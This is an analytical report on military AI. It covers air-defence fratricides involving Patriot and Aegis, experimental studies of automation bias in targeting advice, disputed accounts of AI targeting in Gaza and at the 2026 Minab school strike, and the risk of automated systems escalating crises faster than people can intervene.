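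Some Chinese companies also say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that it was his company's main AI objective. Their results are consistent with a serious effort. Graylin himself estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three. Copying American models may explain part of that progress, but a country interested only in using existing AI would not need to stay so close to the frontier.

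Graylin writes that Chinese companies released open models for their own commercial reasons, so it is also misleading to say that "China" chose to release them. Alibaba wanted more customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted outside developers to build on its models. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before it became famous in January 2025. The Chinese state can still redirect these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

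Graylin compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. The United States hunts it alone and risks getting nothing, while China collects hares. But the comparison assumes that no country can build superintelligence by itself, and the two sides of the American debate disagree about that.

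His military argument, which is more practical, is that armed forces need tested models that fit into their operations more than they need the newest ones. American certification for classified work can take over a year, and he cites reports that planners of the Iran campaign used a 20-month-old version of Claude. He thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. That could let the PLA field models sooner, but if the complaints about testing standards are accurate, the PLA may also be fielding them without knowing how they fail.

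The public evidence is consistent with a government that puts adoption first while some of its companies pursue AGI with too few chips, but it doesn't rule out a secret state programme. Webster raises the possibility that China is considering a huge data centre for AGI at a military complex near Beijing. If the government began building training centres on an American scale, or let its laboratories buy all the foreign chips they could get, that would be better evidence of a change in policy than officials' statements about AGI.

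## What went wrong with the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems?

Computers have helped air defence crews choose and fire at targets for decades, so air defence has the longest record of automated weapons failing. In four cases, American crews using the Patriot and Aegis systems shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them, killing 293 people. Technical faults contributed to three of these. In the deadliest, the system's data were largely right, but the crew misread them. Both systems follow rules that people wrote, so they count as existing AI only if the term is broad enough to include decades-old software.

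### Why did armed forces automate air defence first?

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. If the radar first detects it 27 km away, the missile will arrive in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km away, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The interceptor takes five to six seconds to cover that distance, so the ship must launch it within about 68 seconds against the slower missile and 19 seconds against the faster one. Before then, the crew has to notice the object, work out what it is and make sure it isn't friendly. Several missiles arriving together would leave even less time for each.

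Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defence system, for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators and that defending against one requires a high level of automation. But he criticises the Army for using this automation in the wrong conditions.

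Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The engagement logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its algorithms too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

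Crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident, kept relying on automatic mode, and reduced its crews' experience and training. He warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. Hawley is describing his own ignored advice, but he reports that a specialist on the Army's later investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

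### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

Patriot's computer identifies a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, covered the many models available worldwide instead of just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them.

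The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. That figure includes the interceptor's flight, but the flight probably explains only part of the difference.

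The crew also checked the object with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an interrogator sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean either an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. A complete loss of power would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too, so the missing codes may not have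 mattered here.

The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon chose its own targets. A wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

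If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, which would also have prevented the mistake. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had also neglected false alarms.

US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the rules of engagement and the route that planners had given the Tornado. The two findings are compatible because the crew followed rules that were too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

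### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard, but it failed ten days later. They had kept the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

Hawley gives the sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
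2. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, as The Register (2004) reported, and died instantly.

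An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He is right that the reprimand did not address the larger fault. With the safeguard in place, a routine order to prepare became an order to fire, and the safeguard worked only if one person remembered this while apparently under missile attack.

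### How often was Patriot wrong?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or deaths. Counting the two friendly aircraft, Patriot made 11 engagements, of which 18% were fratricides.

Yet two aircraft out of 41,000 coalition sorties is a rate of only about one in 20,000. Both figures are accurate, and they differ because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. Alongside nine genuine alarms, that would make almost a third of its alarms wrong.

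The board said that crews' trust in a largely automatic system would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which most alarms would be real. That trust was poorly suited to conditions when many friendly aircraft were flying, even though the software was the same.

The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The data links between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar aircraft were much weaker than people assumed, and a battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

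### What changed after 2003

The quickest remedy came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no losses. It was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

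Other changes were less drastic. The RAF was to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off and modify the Tornado so that every IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications.

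Hawley thinks the Army did not go far enough. Training was not much longer, and routine postings still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight across the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The victims were foreign civilians, so this was not fratricide.

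Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. They were exchanging fire with Iranian boats and believed an Iranian fighter was approaching. The Navy's inquiry attributed the misreading largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of autonomy in air defence, uses Flight 655 and the Patriot fratricides to examine the human role in targeting decisions. The Patriot crews might have avoided disaster by trusting their system less, while the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust theirs more. Teaching operators to distrust computers in general would therefore not have prevented all of these deaths.

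### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had answered American air strikes with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The carrier's strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

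As the American jets came back to land, the Gettysburg fired at two of them, mistaking them for cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later, with many of its conclusions blacked out. The investigation, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes failures in most of the equipment that should have identified the jets. IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could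 land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were tagged as "unknown" rather than "friendly". Published accounts don't make clear how much the software, rather than the sailors, was responsible for then identifying the jets as missiles.

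The correct information reached the strike group too late. The group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what it had taken for an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so having someone who could intervene gave no protection in practice.

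The ship and the carrier also had little practice working together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. One strike group official told investigators that their joint training had consisted of moving down a list, with no chance to learn from what went wrong.

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost situational awareness, and his team couldn't help him regain it. The Navy removed him in January 2025. Task & Purpose reports that investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

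The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributory causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a mistake. It leaves out the equipment, and so understates how much the technology contributed. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships other than the Gettysburg, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

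### How much was automation bias?

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Airliner, 1988 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error | Broad criteria, failed transponder | False missile track | Not the main cause | IFF and Link 16 faults |
| Over-trust | Strong | Strong | No, the crew misread correct data | Partial |
| Misreading under stress | Little sign | An order had an unintended effect | Main cause | Strong |
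| Poor training | Yes | Yes | Less clear | Yes |
| Poor links between units | Yes | Yes | Less clear | Yes |

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of automation bias, although the crew had little evidence to weigh against the computer's classification and were following Army policy in trusting it. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is partly a case of automation bias, because people believed there was a missile when there wasn't. But the officer who gave the fatal order wanted more time before firing, so confusion about the system's mode matters at least as much as excessive trust.

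The Vincennes case is evidence against automation bias as a general explanation, while the Gettysburg case is mixed. The Gettysburg's crew wrongly assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working, which is a form of over-trust. But they were also tired of surprises from an enemy that had just fired real missiles, and they missed or ignored calls to stop.

### Why is it hard to supervise a machine?

A general involved in the Army's review of the 2003 shootdowns described a Patriot operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert through the boredom. Operators who have only been watching are slow to notice when something goes wrong and to regain control. They also get less practice at the skills they would then need.

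Hawley therefore rejects the idea that automation lets an army use less skilled people. An operator who is supposed to overrule a computer has to understand how it reaches its decisions and when it is likely to be wrong. Without training in this, he argues, the crew makes so little difference that the system is in effect fully automatic. American rules have long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says nobody has clearly defined the term and it can mean little more than having someone at the controls.

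The Chinese military hopes to make up for weak officers with decision-support systems, but it would face this problem. Ukraine's guided drones largely avoid it because the pilot has already chosen the target and does not have to catch the computer's mistakes in identifying it.

Some organisations do manage complex machinery safely for years, including the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Hawley attributed their success to habits such as constantly looking for small errors before they grow. He did not think Patriot units had reached that standard. Organisations that reach it may have to develop a subculture at odds with the rest of their service, which makes their success difficult to copy across an army.

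### Do these lessons apply to systems that learn from data?

Most of the human problems in this history carry over to newer systems, and Hawley objects to people who respond to it with "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." An operator can get bored, trust a screen too much or misunderstand an order whether the software follows written rules or has learned from data. When threats are rare, a high proportion of alarms will still be false unless the software is extremely accurate.

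Mistakes are harder to diagnose in software that learns from data. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators could examine its criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. A neural network has no such list for engineers to read. They can test and retrain it, but they may not find out why it made a particular mistake, and retraining may introduce others.

Machine learning might make a system less brittle. With enough examples, software could learn differences between a descending jet and a missile that programmers never thought to write down. But friendly jets with broken transponders rarely fly straight towards a radar at night, so the training data may contain hardly any examples. Image-recognition software in Ukraine has also had trouble with unfamiliar or disguised targets.

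Staff choosing targets from a list often have more time to check the evidence than a Patriot crew does. Experiments on automation bias test whether people do so. But if commanders respond to faster software by demanding more targets, they could recreate the time pressure that air defence crews cannot avoid.

Frequent updates also make it harder for crews to learn when to trust a system, which was less of a problem with older systems. Hawley wants crews to build trust gradually by learning from experience where a system is reliable. Patriot stayed in service long enough for that, even if the Army didn't use the time well. The Pentagon's rush to adopt new frontier models and Ukraine's constant retraining leave crews much less time. Each update may fix known errors, but it can also invalidate what crews have learned about when to distrust the system.

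## Do people catch the errors in AI targeting advice?

Extra time to review a target helps only if reviewers have something to check the advice against. In experiments, people resist wrong advice fairly well when they can see the evidence for themselves, but most follow it when they can't, even if it is random. In the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, evidence of the mistake existed but apparently never reached the people who approved the target.

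### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

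After most answers, a supposed teammate gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its identification was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

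Participants changed their answer after about 23% of recommendations. With AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, which was scored on knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, those with middling scores 25%, and those with the highest scores 16%. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

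These figures also count good and bad changes of mind together, so the study is better evidence about who listens to AI than about who catches its mistakes. Participants had good reason to want help, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin.

### Do future officers do better?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

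The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those rates include the rounds, about half of the total, in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. In a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Across all rounds, the cadets also switched more often with a well-tested adviser (8.5% of the time) than with one still in testing (4.6%). The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

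Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets started out much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right against 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which AI chatbots became common. The cadets were also students answering a short survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

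A person can also miss an AI's error by making the same one. If a cadet mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI did too, the cadet had no reason to switch, so the mistake does not count as automation bias in the study. Since cadets got 23% of the practice aircraft wrong, shared mistakes were probably more common than cases in which a cadet gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice.

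The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so these trials seem to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

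### What if nobody can check the answer?

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission had no way to check a robot's advice. They saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

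The robot's opinion was random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong. It disagreed with them half the time, and they then reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory (135 people) and 67% online (423 people). In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72% initially to 54% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%.

These were students and online participants, not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. Their percentages count only cases in which the robot disagreed, so they are not directly comparable with the West Point ones. The gap is still large, most likely because the cadets could look at the aircraft while these participants had only an uncertain memory. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it initially.

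Cadets can also be easy to sway when a question has no clear answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser in command exercises. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

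Some of them might have changed their minds even without advice, and there was no comparison group to check this. But deciding how many civilian deaths a strike can justify is a judgement of this kind, and an officer cannot settle it by looking more closely at an image.

### What happens when review time falls?

Suppose a decision-support system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each target, catch half of the errors and approve everything else, so 50 wrong targets get through. If the commander then cuts the review to two minutes to get faster results, and reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, 80 wrong targets get through.

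The saving in time also lets the same staff review five times as many targets.

| Case (illustrative numbers) | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught | Wrong but approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute review | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Two-minute review | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Two-minute review, same staff hours | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 8.2% |

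Wrong approvals have risen eightfold, although the software is just as accurate as before. A commander who looked only at the last column might not be alarmed. To get back to 50 wrong approvals at the faster pace, the system's error rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.25%.

More accurate software might also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

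### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried review come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military said an AI system called the Gospel helped it quickly identify enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023.

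*‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine (Abraham, 2024), reported that the army had used the other system, Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Lavender ranked Gaza's whole population by how likely each person was to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*.

In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to the report, the army knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these errors, because it can't show whether a man is a militant.

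The army denies most of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one (The Washington Times, 2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, in a statement quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). A report in the AI Incident Database says the army's rules require analysts to verify targets independently. But it also says the army acknowledged in November 2023 using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

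Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence suggests the Israeli army put speed ahead of accuracy, but says nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

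If commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate, the problem was their policy, and training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have fixed it. The same is largely true of Abraham's account, in which the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the reasons behind them. Gaza is therefore weak evidence about automation bias on either account.

### The school in Minab

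On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths; earlier Iranian and UN figures were at least 168. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school had been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

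The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's report. The officials blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. They also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had cut its civilian-protection staff.

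American databases still listed the site as a military facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Satellite pictures showed a playground and separate entrances.

There is good evidence that AI was part of the process that produced the day's targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Unnamed officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is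 no evidence its software caused the strike.

No public evidence shows that AI decided on the strike by itself. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, and the retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That person could still have shown automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. But an outdated database entry could also have misled planners who weren't using AI, so the claim that AI helped cause the strike remains an allegation.

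If the officials are right, the staff made what psychologists call an error of omission, failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The West Point experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so its encouraging results don't cover the kind of failure officials describe at Minab.

### What do language models change?

Older recognition software might label a building "military, 62%". A language model can write a paragraph explaining why the building is a barracks, and the paragraph will read just as well if the records it relies on are ten years old. Military Times reports that Claude, inside Maven, drafts a legal justification for each strike. A reviewer may then read a well-argued case for the strike before looking at any evidence.

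*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) says such advice is harder to judge because fluent explanations make it seem more credible and the model's tone is equally confident on every subject, which leaves users without expertise few clues to its accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also warns that fluency may worsen automation bias.

The effect may be small for simple identifications. In the online drone experiment, participants reversed their answer in 68 to 69% of disagreements with talking robots and in 65% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. But the robots only made remarks such as "I don't agree", whereas a language model can argue from evidence.

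Language models also change often, which leaves officers little time to learn where each version fails. No published experiment seems to have had officers judge targets with a language model's advice, so nobody knows how much either problem matters in practice.

### Could AI still reduce civilian harm?

People make many targeting errors without AI. Even with no time limit and nothing hidden, the cadets misidentified almost a quarter of the practice aircraft. An aid that was right 90% of the time would have improved their results even if they had followed it blindly. The crew of the Vincennes might not have shot down Flight 655 if they had trusted their computer.

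Militaries could also use AI to look for reasons not to strike. Software that compared recent pictures of Minab with the database entry might have detected the playground. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. This is a more promising use of AI than producing target lists faster, though no results are public.

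The evidence that AI has already made war safer for civilians is much weaker. Israel's claim about the Gospel comes from the army that used it, and outsiders can't check the claim. A lower error rate also may not reduce total harm. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but an army carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half.

### Which remedies work?

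Some evidence supports training, but the West Point study did not assign cadets to it at random, so the trained cadets' better judgement may have other causes. The nine-country study suggests that a little training could even backfire, since people with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow its advice. A one-day course might give officers confidence in a system without teaching them where it fails.

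Another remedy is to show users how uncertain the advice is. The experiments came closest to testing this when they told participants how well tested the adviser was overall, rather than giving a score for each target. This information influenced cadets but barely affected the public. Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or take too much effort to follow.

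Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or giving the recommendation only when they ask for it. Measures like these reduced over-trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiment had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deliberating first may not help much if people have no evidence to recheck.

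A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers who each caught half the errors would let 25 wrong targets through instead of 50. If both relied on the same outdated database, the second might catch none of the errors the database caused. At Minab, the useful second check would have been a fresh look at the satellite pictures, or a link to the system that held the analyst's note from 2019. Looking at fresh pictures of every target takes time, which a commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day may not allow.

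## Could military AI escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it?

A mistake like the one at Minab could do far more damage in a crisis between nuclear powers, because the other side might retaliate. Inadvertent escalation is when a conflict grows more severe though neither side intended it. AI could cause it if opposing automated systems react to each other before anyone can intervene, if leaders have less time to decide and more reason to strike first, or if one side mistakes a machine's error for a deliberate order. AI is not publicly known to have escalated a crisis between major powers in any of these ways, so most of the evidence comes from games and simulations. A false alarm or a misread act is probably a more immediate danger than a war fought at machine speed.

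### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose two navies have armed drone boats in the same strait, each with permission to return fire.

1. One boat's software mistakes a signal flare for a missile launch and fires at the nearest enemy boat.
2. The enemy boats detect the shot and fire back.
3. The first navy's network tells all its boats that they are under attack, and they begin to treat every enemy craft as hostile.
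4. Missile batteries on shore detect the launches and join in.

Every step after the first follows rules that people approved, and the battle may be well under way before an officer understands how it began. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that he worries about such a "flash war". He compares it to the stock market's "flash crash".

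On 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling, an investment fund began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

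At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned and its price began to recover, according to a joint report by the American market regulators, the SEC and CFTC. Many shares kept swinging wildly for several more minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion, though the market regained most of that the same afternoon. Exchanges later added "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single stock.

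### What would serve as a pause between enemies?

The five-second trading halt worked because one exchange could impose it on everyone at once, and no trader could use it to destroy a rival. Enemies in a war have no shared authority that could stop both sides at once. Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in war, and a side that stops firing first may lose its ships.

A phone call between capitals would probably come too late to stop the escalation. Even within one American strike group, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order after the USS Gettysburg began shooting at friendly jets.

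Each side could build limits into its own weapons without the enemy's consent. A drone boat might stop firing after three shots until a person let it continue, or be unable to fire outside a set area. But an enemy that learned of the three-shot limit could exploit it by sending four boats.

Safety rules could prevent some of the incidents that might start a crisis. Some existing rules for ships and aircraft require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty, and others cover only craft with crews. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new rules for uncrewed craft even if China rejects or breaks them (Breaking Defense, 2024).

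Physical limits also slow a war down. Software can place thousands of trades in a second, but missiles take time to arrive and ships run out of them. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, where attacks don't require moving missiles or ships. It could still spread beyond cyberspace, for example if malware disabled part of a nuclear command system and the victim took this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

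Scharre expects it will be several decades before machines fight along a whole front too quickly for people to intervene. CNAS (2021) adds that leaders who lost control of such a war might find it harder to end.

### Less time, and a reason to strike first

AI can put pressure on leaders even when it doesn't control any weapons. A nuclear-armed state needs to be able to retaliate after an attack, so it hides missiles on lorries and in submarines. Suppose a rival starts using AI to search satellite pictures and sonar recordings for them. The state cannot tell how well the search works, so it may plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before it loses its missiles. The rival sees these forces go on alert and has a reason to strike them first. Experts convened by RAND worried that AI could make states feel vulnerable in this way, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could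 Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

Disarming a nuclear power would be extremely difficult. Suppose it has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker would destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time, and one surviving launcher could destroy a city. With a 95% chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all falls below 1%. The attacker's odds would improve if the launchers shared a weakness, such as a single communications network.

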